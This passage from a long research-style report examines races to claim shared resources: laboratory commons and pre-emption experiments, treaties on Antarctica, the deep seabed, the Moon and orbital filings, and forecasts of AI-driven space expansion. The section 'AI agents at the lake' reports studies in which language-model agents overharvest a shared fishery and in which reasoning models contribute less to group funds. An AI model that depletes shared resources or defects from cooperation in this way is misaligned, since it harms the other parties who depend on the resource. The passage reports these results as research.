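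The more detailed predictions were less accurate. In theory, when the range of possible pool sizes is narrow, players share out the smallest possible pool, so their requests fall slightly as the range widens and rise only after it passes about 90 points. *Common pool resource dilemmas under uncertainty* (Budescu and colleagues, 1995) tested this with ranges from 10 to 560 points wide. Mantilla reports that only 31 of the 60 participants behaved as predicted.

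Psychologists disagree about why uncertainty makes people ask for more. Some experiments point to wishful thinking, in which people imagine a large pool because they want one. In others, only people who had scored as selfish or competitive on a separate test asked for more under uncertainty. The two explanations could apply to different people.

Botelho, Dinar and colleagues (2014), in *Time and uncertainty in resource dilemmas*, point out that a larger request is not always bad for the group. In the table above, the best request rises from 75 to 100 between the two uncertain pools, because the wider range includes some very large pools. In their own experiment, players could keep drawing on the resource, but the game ended if they asked for too much, which gave them a strong reason to be careful. Even so, when uncertainty was high, they often took so much that the game ended at once. They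 kept the resource going for longer when uncertainty was lower.

In *Appropriation behaviour predicted by environmental uncertainty, but not social uncertainty* (2025), Spencer, Bonfrisco and Russell studied 83 pairs of players. How much they took depended on uncertainty about the resource but not on uncertainty about their partner. Not knowing how many rivals there are can make people more careful. In one experiment that Mantilla describes, people asked for less when their group might have anywhere from three to seven members than when they knew it had five.

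The players in Budescu and colleagues' experiments knew the odds, which real claimants seldom do. Aflaki (2010), in *The Effect of Environmental Uncertainty on the Tragedy of the Commons*, shows mathematically that people who dislike unknown odds may ask for less as the odds become vaguer. The rise in requests in those experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how people would claim a resource that nobody has surveyed.

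### A line that nobody can locate

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) studies whether groups will pay to avoid a disaster when they don't know how much is enough. The paper is about climate change, but the problem also arises with fish stocks that might collapse.

Five hundred German students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Some groups knew they needed 150 chips. For others, the number could be anywhere in a range centred on 150, and they learned it only after buying.

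When the others have bought almost enough chips to be safe, buying another expensive chip costs a student a net €0.95. If the required number could be anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, the extra chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by *1/R*, which is worth *15/R* euros. It is therefore worth buying only if *R* is less than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed with a range of 10 and fail with a range of 20.

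| Chips needed | Result for ten groups | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | 1 had about a 7% chance | 18% |

The results changed between the second and third rows even though the students stood to lose the same €15 and the average number of chips was the same. An earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that uncertainty about the size of the loss made no such difference. Groups still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold at all, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

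An agreement not to claim a resource could have the same problem. The parties would each have a strong reason to comply if they knew that a single violation would end the agreement, but if it might survive several, each could hope that its own violation would do no harm. The experiment did not test such an agreement, and the parties to a treaty can decide in advance what will end it, whereas they cannot choose where a tipping point in nature lies.

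### Whether people pre-empt

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008 working paper, final version 2010) reports the best laboratory test of pre-emption. In each round, 72 students watched the value of an investment, which moved up and down but tended to rise, and could vanish at any moment. Each student had a private cost between 50 and 80 points and could invest once, earning the value at that moment minus the cost. They played ten rounds alone, then 25 in groups of three in which only the first to invest earned anything, then ten more alone.

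The experiment had two versions. In one, a student with a cost of 60 and no rivals should have waited to invest until the value reached about 90. In the other, the same student should have waited until about 108, because the investment was less likely to vanish. With two rivals, that student should have invested when the value was no more than about 67 in either version.

The results mostly fitted the theory. When students played alone, half of the investments came before the value reached about 80 in the first version and 87 in the second. When they had rivals, half came before it reached 66 or 67. Waiting was worth more in the second version, and students playing alone waited longer in it, but those with rivals did not. If real claimants behave the same way, telling them that a resource will be worth much more later may do little to slow a race.

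The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time, and the one with the highest cost less than 5%. So even when a race begins too early, the resource can still go to whoever can use it at the lowest cost.

Students departed from the theory in other ways. Even without rivals, they usually invested sooner than they should have, so impatience explains part of their haste. With rivals, they should have demanded a smaller profit when their costs were higher, but many seem to have aimed for the same profit every time. That target began at about seven or eight points and shrank by 0.1 to 0.2 points a round, so practice made them hurry more.

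Going first may also make people feel that they deserve more. Mantilla reviews experiments in which players took turns asking for points from a pool. Those who went early asked for more, even when later players could not see what they had taken and so had no reason to make room for them. The advantage was much smaller when researchers randomly assigned players a fixed place in the order than when players won their place in an auction or a quiz. This suggests that people may accept a first claim more readily if they think the claimant earned it, and gives some support to the older idea that first possession rests on custom as well as force.

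### AI agents at the lake

Researchers have begun running similar experiments with language models instead of students. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, the first widely used test of this kind. In it, five AI agents share a lake, a pasture or a river that their factories pollute.

In the fishing version, the lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then learn what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes, but the fish population collapses if less than five tonnes are left. Each agent can therefore catch ten tonnes a month without reducing the stock from one month to the next.

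Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, and most groups used up the resource before the simulated year ended. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents took more when they could not talk to each other. They did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone caught as much as they planned to. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most of the models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their catches.

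Pedro Curvo and colleagues repeated some of these tests in 2025 and added newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. Large models could sustain the resource even without the prompt about everyone doing the same, but small models needed it. In mixed groups, the stronger models led the weaker ones to take less.

The best models of late 2026 can easily work out that ten tonnes each is safe, but an agent that knows the safe catch may still exceed it. Two other studies from 2025 suggest that better reasoning can make models less cooperative. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado had AI agents choose between keeping 100 points and giving them to a fund that benefited the whole group. GPT-4o gave its points 96% of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, did so 20% of the time. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that several reasoning models also contributed less than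 ordinary ones when agents could pay to punish one another.

These two studies asked agents to give something up for the group rather than to leave fish in a lake, and people often treat those choices differently. All four studies used models that are now well behind the best ones, so their success rates are a poor guide to current systems. The studies are more useful for showing that a model can be skilled without exercising restraint.

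The agents also had nothing to gain or lose. A prompt told them they were fishers, and a different prompt might have produced different behaviour. Their training text probably included many discussions of overfishing, so a model might recognise the problem and give the approved answer. Copies of one model may also agree with each other unusually easily. Agents working for competing companies or governments would have different instructions, and their owners could replace an agent that held back while its rivals did not.

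### Comparing the laboratory with the field

Laboratory and field results match most closely on guaranteed shares. *Comparing regulations to protect the commons* (Ambec, Garapin and colleagues, 2009) tested tradable quotas, fixed quotas and an access fee that funded a subsidy to users. All three reduced use of the resource by about the same amount, although results varied more under the fee. None made every user better off, contrary to the theoretical prediction. People in Icelandic fishing towns likewise complained that catch shares did not make everyone better off.

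The experiments and the historical cases agree less about whether talking helps. Governments discussed Antarctic whaling every year and the race for whales continued, whereas a few minutes of discussion before each round was enough for eight students with 10 tokens each to stop wasting money. But nobody new could join the students' group, everyone had the same number of tokens, and they all knew exactly which total was best. The frontier claim clubs had similar advantages only until newcomers arrived.

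The size of the loss also differs. Groups of eight who did not talk kept about a third of the possible surplus, while high-seas fleets as a whole may earn almost nothing before subsidies. The theory predicts a larger loss when there are more users. These experiments also included nothing like subsidies.

Most participants were students who played for an hour or two. In the pre-emption experiment they earned an average of $19.56. Buckley and colleagues list several later experiments with people who make their living from shared resources, which makes it less likely that the results apply only to students. Larger stakes, which are harder to reproduce, could make people more careful or make losing to a rival seem unbearable.

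The experiment's repetition matters most when comparing it with claims that last, because a student who lost one investment could try for another a minute later, while someone who loses land to a rival may never get another chance at it. Anderson and colleagues' students also could not talk to their rivals before investing, so the experiment cannot show whether students would have kept a promise to wait when the first person to break it would take everything.

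## Treaty records: claims held back in Antarctica, the seabed and space

Governments have agreed to make no new territorial claims in Antarctica and none at all to the deep seabed or the Moon, and for decades they have mostly kept those agreements. The treaties are therefore the closest thing to a test of whether rivals will hold back when the first to act could make a lasting gain. They also offset a bias in the other cases, since historians and economists wrote about Africa, Oklahoma and halibut because people rushed to claim them.

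### What a few chosen cases can establish

Studying only rushes cannot show how often rivalry leads to one. Suppose that 100 resources came within reach, that people rushed for ten of them, and that all ten had rival claimants. If 60 of the other 90 also had rivals, only one in seven resources with rivals set off a rush. Nobody has compiled the full list, and slow settlement, such as a valley filled over fifty years, is rarely written about. Adding three famous treaties does not fix this, because people remember them for holding claims back.

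*Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, examines how officials use historical comparisons by studying the American decision to fight in Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam with Korea, with the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. Khong argues that they used these comparisons to decide what kind of problem they faced and which options might work, as well as to defend choices they had already made. He also found that officials tended to pick a comparison for its surface resemblance and then explain away the differences. George Ball, a senior diplomat, changed few minds when he pointed out that South Korea had had a far more stable government than South Vietnam.

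If Khong is right, historical comparisons are better for finding questions than for estimating probabilities. The partition of Africa shows that a rumour about a rival can lead a government to take land it has no use for. Whether this could happen on the Moon depends on who could get there, what they would want and what they would know about each other, which only evidence about the Moon can show.

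### Antarctica: seven claims on hold

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica between 1908 and 1943: Britain, New Zealand, France, Australia, Norway, Chile and Argentina. The British, Chilean and Argentine claims overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula, and about 15% of the continent has no claimant. Britain could immediately use its claim to charge whalers for licences. Norway's claim was closer to pre-emption, since Norway announced it in January 1939, days before a German expedition reached the same coast.

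The rivalry grew more dangerous after that, although nobody could make money from the land itself. Britain set up secret bases in 1944, partly to keep Argentina out. In 1946–47 the United States sent about 4,700 men to Antarctica, with orders that included strengthening its potential claim. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay.

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Article IV leaves territorial claims undecided. No party gives up its claim by signing, and no party has to recognise anyone else's. The United States and Russia kept what Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* calls a "basis of claim", reserving the right to make a claim. The article's second paragraph, which Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Antarctic Treaty* reproduces, bans new or larger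 claims while the treaty is in force and provides that nothing anyone does in that time can support or weaken a claim.

That last rule is the reverse of effective occupation. A new Antarctic base gives its owner no legal advantage, so other countries have less reason to build their own in response. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Antarctic territorial claims*, the treaty put aside the potential for conflict over sovereignty. Each party may also inspect any other party's station at any time.

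Some claimants behaved as if occupation still mattered. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to one of its bases, where she gave birth in January 1978 to the first person known to have been born on the continent. In 2004 Australia sent a United Nations commission data on the seabed off its Antarctic territory, then asked the commission not to consider it for the time being. Australia evidently wanted the data on file in case the treaty ever failed. Countries that joined the treaty later also have a reason to build in Antarctica, because they get a vote only if they do substantial research there, for example by setting up a station.

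Minerals were harder to deal with than bases, because allowing mining meant deciding who received the royalties, which would reopen the question of ownership. After six years of talks, the parties agreed in 1988 on a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Australia and France refused to ratify it the next year. In 1991 the parties instead signed a protocol that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban has no end date, although people often say it expires in 2048. From that year a party with a vote can ask for a conference to review it, but the parties can lift it only if binding rules on mining are in place.

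Nobody has had much to gain by breaking the mining ban. Ice more than a mile thick covers most of the rock, and miners can find the same minerals more cheaply elsewhere. In the terms of the settling example, the year when racers would break even has not come. This is a good explanation for the lack of mines, but it doesn't explain why the quarrel over bases died down, because governments had been paying for that quarrel without any prospect of profit. The treaty therefore probably deserves real credit for calming a contest driven by fear of rivals, but so far much less for preventing a race for profit.

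Inspections also can't reliably detect prospecting for valuable resources, because a survey for oil looks much like ordinary geology, which the protocol allows. In 2024 the geographer Klaus Dodds told a British parliamentary committee that Russian seismic work in the Weddell Sea might be prospecting.

Fish and krill, which companies can sell now, better show what happens when restraint means giving up income. In the mid-1990s illegal boats caught more Patagonian toothfish in the Southern Ocean than legal ones did, and reducing their share took years of port checks and catch documents. For krill, governments had agreed to limit the catch in the main fishing area to 620,000 tonnes a year and to spread it out so that boats would not strip the waters where penguins feed. In 2024 they failed to renew the rule on spreading the catch. The next season the fleets crowded into the best grounds and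 reached the overall limit for the first time, in early August. The managers then closed the fishery, so the limit held, although the race to catch krill within it had got worse.

### The deep seabed

Potato-sized nodules rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the deep Pacific floor. Sailors on HMS Challenger first hauled some up in 1873, and for most of a century nobody tried to own them. In the 1960s mining engineers began to predict enormous profits. President Johnson warned in 1966 against "a race to grab and to hold the lands under the high seas", which he called a new form of colonial competition. The next year Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, asked the United Nations to declare the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind.

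In 1974, while diplomats were still negotiating rules for the seabed, the company Deepsea Ventures sent the US secretary of state a notice claiming the exclusive right to mine about 60,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor. The State Department declined to recognise the claim, which was worthless without a government's backing.

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, bars states from claiming sovereignty over the seabed beyond national waters and requires them to share the benefits of mining there. The International Seabed Authority, which is based in Jamaica and has more than 170 members, licenses companies. A company that wanted to explore for nodules originally had to propose an area big enough for two mines. The Authority then chose half to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise. Only the company had surveyed the area, but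 because it did not know which half it would keep, it had a reason to make the two halves equally valuable.

The United States objected to the treaty's mining rules and never joined. A 1994 agreement softened the rules enough for most other rich countries to ratify the treaty.

An exploration contract gives its holder exclusive rights to a site and priority for mining it. Holders seem to have behaved much like the secure owner in the settling example, who has no need to hurry. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), many contractors have spent far less than they had planned. They blame the lack of finished rules for commercial mining, which the Authority has been writing for years. Contractors must also give back parts of their areas over time. In 2026 South Korea returned a third of one area and a German institute returned three-quarters of another.

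Nauru, a Pacific island state, sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. In 2021 Nauru used a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish the rules. The Authority missed the 2023 deadline. By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause, while others, including China, wanted the rules completed.

The strongest challenge came from outside the treaty system. In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American arm would apply to mine the seabed under a 1980 US law that had been largely unused. On 24 April President Trump ordered officials to speed up such licences. Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes the order's purpose as securing a supply of key minerals and reducing dependence on other states, often geopolitical rivals. Rivalry between states was therefore a reason to claim early. No company had ever mined the deep seabed commercially,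 so nobody yet knew whether it would be profitable.

The position in late 2026 is unsettled:

- In June a second applicant, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., cleared an early stage of the American process, according to Schuler (2026), in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*.
- In July the Authority's council again failed to finish the mining rules. It also extended an exploration contract for a subsidiary of The Metals Company while the parent was seeking American permits for the same areas, as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports.
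- By the end of September the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had certified the company's exploration application, a step short of a licence. Conservation groups sued, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).
- In November the company said it expected a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

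The United States also awarded its first deep-sea exploration leases in November, but these are in its own waters, where it needs no other country's agreement. A company bid $6 million, or about 19 cents an acre, for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

The Metals Company's subsidiary keeps its contract with the Authority if the international system survives, and the company's American arm may hold a licence if that system collapses. Greenpeace complains that data the company collected under the international contracts went into the American application. The Authority has struggled to respond. When it asked contractors about possible breaches of their obligations, two of the company's subsidiaries took the Authority to an international tribunal, which in July told it to explain its procedure. The Authority's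 members also could not agree on whether to ask the tribunal for an opinion on mining outside the convention. One proposed question was whether the convention's ban on appropriation now binds countries that never signed it.

The United States never made this promise, and it told the July meeting that it had not approved any application, so the case is not evidence that governments break their promises as soon as a profit is in sight. It does show that one capable outsider can strain a regime of some 170 members before anyone has earned money from the resource. Delay probably made that easier, because governments had agreed that nobody owned the seabed but then spent three decades failing to agree on how anyone might use it, so the company could present the American route as the only one open.

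### The Moon and the asteroids

Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from appropriating outer space, including the Moon, "by means of use or occupation" as well as by claiming sovereignty. More than 110 countries are parties. Its drafters finished two years before anyone walked on the Moon, when only the United States and the Soviet Union had a chance of getting there. Because neither knew which would be first, each lost little by giving up its own claim in exchange for knowing that the other would have none. The treaty did not end their race to the Moon, which was mainly about prestige, but when the United States won, it planted a flag and claimed no territory.

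The 1979 Moon Agreement was an attempt to settle who would benefit from space mining. It declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and commits its parties to set up rules for mining them when that is about to become feasible. Fewer than twenty countries belong to it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Saudi Arabia left in 2024. Countries that hoped to mine did not want to promise a share of the proceeds before they knew the terms.

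Since 2015 American law has let citizens own and sell material they extract from an asteroid or the Moon, while disclaiming any sovereignty over the place it came from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed similar laws between 2017 and 2021. The Artemis Accords, principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". More than 60 countries have now signed, but not China or Russia, which are planning a lunar base together.

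Supporters compare space mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. They can also note that the American and Soviet governments kept the rocks they brought back from the Moon, and nobody objected. Critics reply that a few hundred kilograms of samples are a weak precedent for an industry. They add that fish stocks can recover, but a company that removes all the ice from a crater has used up the only thing that made the crater valuable. They consider this appropriation "by any other means", which Article II also forbids. In 2020 a Russian space official went further and compared American policy to the colonial seizure of territory.

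The text can be read either way. The American reading has been gaining acceptance because more governments have adopted it and no court has ruled against it. NASA also tried to create a precedent in 2020 by agreeing to buy small amounts of lunar soil from private companies, one of which asked for $1.

If that reading prevails, lunar ice will be like bison on the open plains, where hunters owned only the animals they shot. Nobody could hold a deposit and wait for its value to rise, because a rival could lawfully mine it in the meantime, so each miner would have to start digging early. A ban on owning territory can therefore prevent a race to claim land but encourage a race to extract what is in it.

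The Accords partly remedy this by letting a country announce a temporary "safety zone" around its operations and ask others to coordinate before they enter. Critics regard these zones as the real danger. The zones are meant to prevent accidents, such as a landing that sprays a neighbour's equipment with dust, but the best sites are small. In 2016 Martin Elvis, Tony Milligan and Alanna Krolikowski pointed out that a few ridges near the lunar poles get sunlight almost all the time, which makes them ideal for solar power. A country could control one of these ridges without claiming it, by laying a wire about 100 metres long there as a radio telescope and asking others to stay away to avoid disturbing it.

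Any party can leave the Outer Space Treaty by giving a year's notice. None has, and given existing national laws, a country that wants to mine in space has little reason to leave.

### Filing for orbits

Orbits around the Earth are the one part of space that already makes a lot of money. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, gives priority there to whoever files first. Later operators have to coordinate with earlier filers and avoid interfering with them, even if those filers have launched nothing.

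In the late 1980s Tonga filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator, and planned to rent them out. After protests it settled for six. *One million (paper) satellites* (Falle, Wright and colleagues, 2023) counted proposals for more than a million satellites in filings from 2017 to 2022, including over 300,000 from Rwanda. In July 2023 the two largest constellations, Starlink and OneWeb, had about 5,100 satellites in orbit between them. By November 2025 the total on file had reached 1.8 million, according to an informal ITU estimate in *SNIFFLES I* (2026), a study of satellite interference with radio telescopes.

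In the last week of December 2025, China filed for more than 200,000 satellites, most of them in two constellations of 96,714 each (CGTN, 2026). According to Hill in *Weekly Wrap*, the institute behind them had no website and had registered only on 30 December. An editorial in the state-owned China Daily (2026) argued that low orbits are finite, that latecomers face severe constraints, and that early filing is "indispensable" under a first-come rule. Rosebery made a similar argument about colonies. By June, *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (Forrester, 2026) put the Chinese filing at 244,000, when fewer than 2,000 Chinese-made satellites were in orbit.

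An operator that makes mass filings may not be bluffing, but the ITU's deadlines do little to discourage bluffs. An operator has seven years to put its first satellite into use. In the bands where later deadlines apply, it must then launch 10% of the constellation within two more years, half within five and all within seven, as ITU's *Non-geostationary satellite systems* explains. If it misses the first of these later deadlines, the ITU cuts its entitlement to ten times the number of satellites it has launched. The limit falls to twice the number launched at the second deadline and the actual number at the third.

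An operator that wants 5,000 satellites can file for 100,000. If it has 5,000 in orbit by year nine and launches no more, its claim shrinks to 50,000 that year, 10,000 in year 12 and 5,000 in year 14. It loses nothing by exaggerating, but for up to 14 years later operators have to plan around satellites that never existed. Wright and Falle, in *One million paper satellites*, suggest charging more for large filings or limiting their size. Governments could adopt either idea at an ITU conference in Shanghai in 2027, though Wright and Falle think it may take until 2031.

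Stricter deadlines, like Britain's drilling requirements in the North Sea, could make operators launch sooner, and perhaps more, than made commercial sense.

The largest single request so far came on 30 January 2026, when SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites to serve as AI data centres. It also asked to be exempt from the usual launch deadlines and from the bond that American operators post against missing them, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved the constellation on 25 November but set deadlines. SpaceX needs one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the rest by 2040, as CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports. These are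 the ITU's intervals, counted from the month of the approval. SpaceX, which now has about 11,000 satellites in orbit, would have to launch an average of nearly 200 a day for fourteen years to reach a million on time, not counting replacements.

The licence gives SpaceX no priority over other operators' radio signals. This matters less because the satellites would communicate mostly by laser, which the ITU does not regulate. The scarce resource would be safe room to fly, which no international body allocates. Other operators would have to steer around a million satellites between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up, regardless of the law on appropriation. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, argues that domestic licensing alone should not decide a matter with global consequences. Pultarova (2026), in *Millions of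 satellites orbiting Earth?*, reports that some astronomers hope the International Court of Justice could help slow the growth in satellite numbers.

Crowding also wastes money, as it does in a fishery. Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine estimated in 2020 that operators ignore much of the collision risk they create for others. In their model, an internationally agreed annual fee on each satellite, rising to about $235,000 by 2040, would make the industry about four times as valuable in the long run.

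### Whether restraint has survived profit

| | Main rule agreed before use paid? | Able parties at the time | Value at stake | Means of checking | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minerals | Yes | A few | Unknown, with very high costs | Inspection of any station at any time | No mining |
| Seabed nodules | Yes, but after prospecting began | A few industrial countries | High in forecasts, unproven | Contractors' reports and ship tracking | US processing applications outside the regime |
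| Moon and asteroids | Yes | Two | Unknown | Visits to bases by arrangement | No territorial claims, dispute over mining |
| Low orbits | First-come rule, with launch deadlines added in 2019 | Dozens, and any ITU member can file | High and current | Anyone with radar or a telescope | Mass filing |

Four cases cannot separate the effects of four factors that vary together, but they can rule out some explanations. Being able to see what rivals are doing is clearly not enough to hold back claims. Satellites are the easiest of these activities to monitor, yet the rush is fastest there because the operators are breaking no rule. Having few capable parties helps at the start, though a single one can unsettle the arrangement later, as on the seabed.

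The effects of timing and value are harder to separate. Governments agreed early on Antarctica and the Moon because they had so little to give up. Early agreement may cause restraint, or the low value of the resources may explain both. The only way to tell is to see whether a ban on claims holds once the resource becomes profitable, and neither Antarctic minerals nor the Moon's resources are profitable yet.

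Restraint did survive in an older case, the hunting of North Pacific fur seals. By 1911 hunters from Canada and Japan were shooting the seals at sea, where many of the carcasses sank. This had helped reduce the main American herd from perhaps two million to a couple of hundred thousand. The skins were valuable, and the hunters had a legal right to hunt there. That year Britain (acting for Canada), Japan, Russia and the United States banned hunting at sea. The United States and Russia, which owned the main breeding islands, went on killing seals on land and gave Canada and Japan 15% each of the skins. The herd grew to well over a million before Japan withdrew in 1941. A later treaty restored the ban from 1957 to 1984.

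Under the seal treaty, Canada and Japan received yearly payments for staying away, which they would have lost by cheating. No country receives anything for leaving Antarctica or the Moon alone, and the Seabed Authority will have money to share only once mining begins. The seal treaty also had only four members, two of which controlled the beaches where the seals returned each summer.

In 1988, when satellites in geostationary orbit were already profitable, ITU members set aside certain frequencies and guaranteed every country at least one orbital position in them, whether or not it could build a satellite. Poor countries had feared that rich ones would fill the orbit first. The reserved positions still exist nearly forty years later, and the rich countries have carried on using the rest. Like the seal treaty, the agreement divided the resource rather than pausing its use, so nobody had to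 stop earning money from satellites while the members negotiated.

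## Forecasts: would advanced AI set off a race for resources?

Nobody can yet build large-scale industry in space, so the treaties have never had to restrain anyone who could. Some AI researchers think it will become possible within years of an intelligence explosion. They disagree about whether a race would follow and what governments should do beforehand. All of them reason well beyond the available data, though some of their steps have much better support than others.

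### How soon space could come within reach

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort is growing about 25-fold a year, as companies add chips and make models more efficient. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They calculate that total effort would have to rise about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of progress in that time, because discoveries become harder to make and extra researchers add less and less. They raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their cautious scenario, AI research effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

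Progress could be faster still if AI systems improve their own software and each improvement speeds up the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that this would make AI progress accelerate.

Research alone wouldn't bring the asteroids within reach, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories, power plants and more robots without waiting for human workers. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much. Power use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output, so the time needed depends on how fast it doubles.

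| Time for output to double | Time until industry could use the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 1,100 years |
| 5 years | 220 years |
| 1 year | 44 years |
| 6 months | 22 years |
| 1 month | 3.7 years |

The last seven doublings supply 99% of the total, so the project would look small until shortly before it was finished.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described such a project in a 2013 paper, *Eternity in Six Hours*. Machines would take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next, and the work would take about 31 years. The title refers to their estimate that six hours of the Sun's output could then launch probes towards every galaxy within reach.

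They assumed that collectors would take five years to build, which may be far too slow for factories run by advanced AI. But they didn't account for refining the metal or building the equipment. Their paper is good evidence that physics allows the project, but not that anyone will manage it. A shortage of one rare material or difficulty getting rid of heat could lengthen any of the times in the table.

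Forecasts of fast research are based on measured trends, which may not continue. Fast industrial growth in space is more speculative, because nobody has built a factory that can copy itself, even on Earth.

### Hanson's race across the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models space colonization when nobody can enforce ownership of empty star systems. Colonists travel in craft called seeds, and the first seed to land in a system keeps it. The new colony grows for *s* years and then launches *N* seeds, which fly a distance *x* at speed *v*. Only one in every *A* seeds survives the trip, so each colony founds *G = N/A* new ones. Ignoring the time needed to stop, a generation takes *T = s + x/v* years.

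At the front, every system ahead is empty. If each colony there founded more than one successor, some could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead. This continues until *G = 1*, when a family of colonies that launched any earlier would die out. The colonies that end up at the front maximize *x/T* while still replacing themselves.

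In an example with invented numbers, each flight covers 10 light years at half the speed of light, and one seed in 100 survives. A colony can launch 100 seeds after ten years or 1,000 after twenty. Including the 20-year flight, a colony that launches early founds one successor in 30 years, while a colony that waits founds ten in 40 years. After 1,200 years, the early launchers have spread 400 light years and the colonies that wait have spread 300. The colonies that wait are far more numerous, but they are behind the front.

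This is rent dissipation on an enormous scale, since a colony at the front turns everything it has grown into seeds, and on average only one of them founds a new colony. The colony would also accept having far fewer seeds if they were tougher. If only one in a trillion survived a flight, halving the danger per light year would raise that to one in a million, so a million of the tougher seeds would produce as many survivors as a trillion of the old ones.

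Hanson also found a reason for delay that people who cite the paper often miss. If the danger per light year is constant, he expected colonists with these preferences to stay in our solar system until economic growth stopped accelerating. Until then, each extra year at home lets them send enough additional seeds to more than make up for the lost time. If he is right, an intelligence explosion would first give people a reason to build at home.

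The model holds only if colonies have varied aims, act independently and continue for many generations. Selection of this kind does happen on Earth. In 2006 Ben Phillips and colleagues found that cane toads at the front of their spread across northern Australia had longer legs than toads in areas settled earlier. But if Armstrong and Sandberg are right that one solar system could send probes directly to every reachable galaxy, there might be too few generations for selection to have much effect. Hanson (2008) himself wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

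It is also unclear how much energy a race could use up. A tonne moving at 99% of the speed of light carries as much kinetic energy as the Sun gives off in about a millionth of a second. Going to 99.9% takes three and a half times the energy, and gets a probe to a star ten light years away only 33 days sooner. The necessary travel would therefore take little energy, but claimants who wanted a galaxy badly enough might still use a great deal of it to arrive 33 days sooner.

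Colonists who valued happy lives could travel just as fast as colonists who wanted only to expand. They could build what they cared about in the systems behind the front, where nearly all the settled space would be. They would fall behind only to the extent that they started building too soon.

### Proposals to wait and proposals to divide

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues for delay. A country or company with a temporary lead in technology could gain permanent material superiority by taking the solar system's unowned resources, without attacking anyone. Almost all the other resources that people could ever use lie beyond the solar system, and a decision about who gets them might last indefinitely.

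MacAskill suggests restricting claims by type or quantity, or requiring several governments to approve them. An agreement might take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's. It could also be explicitly temporary. Governments set up Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, under interim agreements, and their temporary status helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An ordinary space treaty could include a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and MacAskill thinks hardly anyone would object to such a clause now.

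MacAskill also thinks that experts in space governance neglect the subject because they consider very rapid expansion in the next 10 to 30 years extremely unlikely. That belief should make a promise easy to obtain, as in 1967, when only two countries had any prospect of reaching the Moon. But governments that think they give up nothing by making a promise are unlikely to pay for inspectors or agree on consequences for breaking it.

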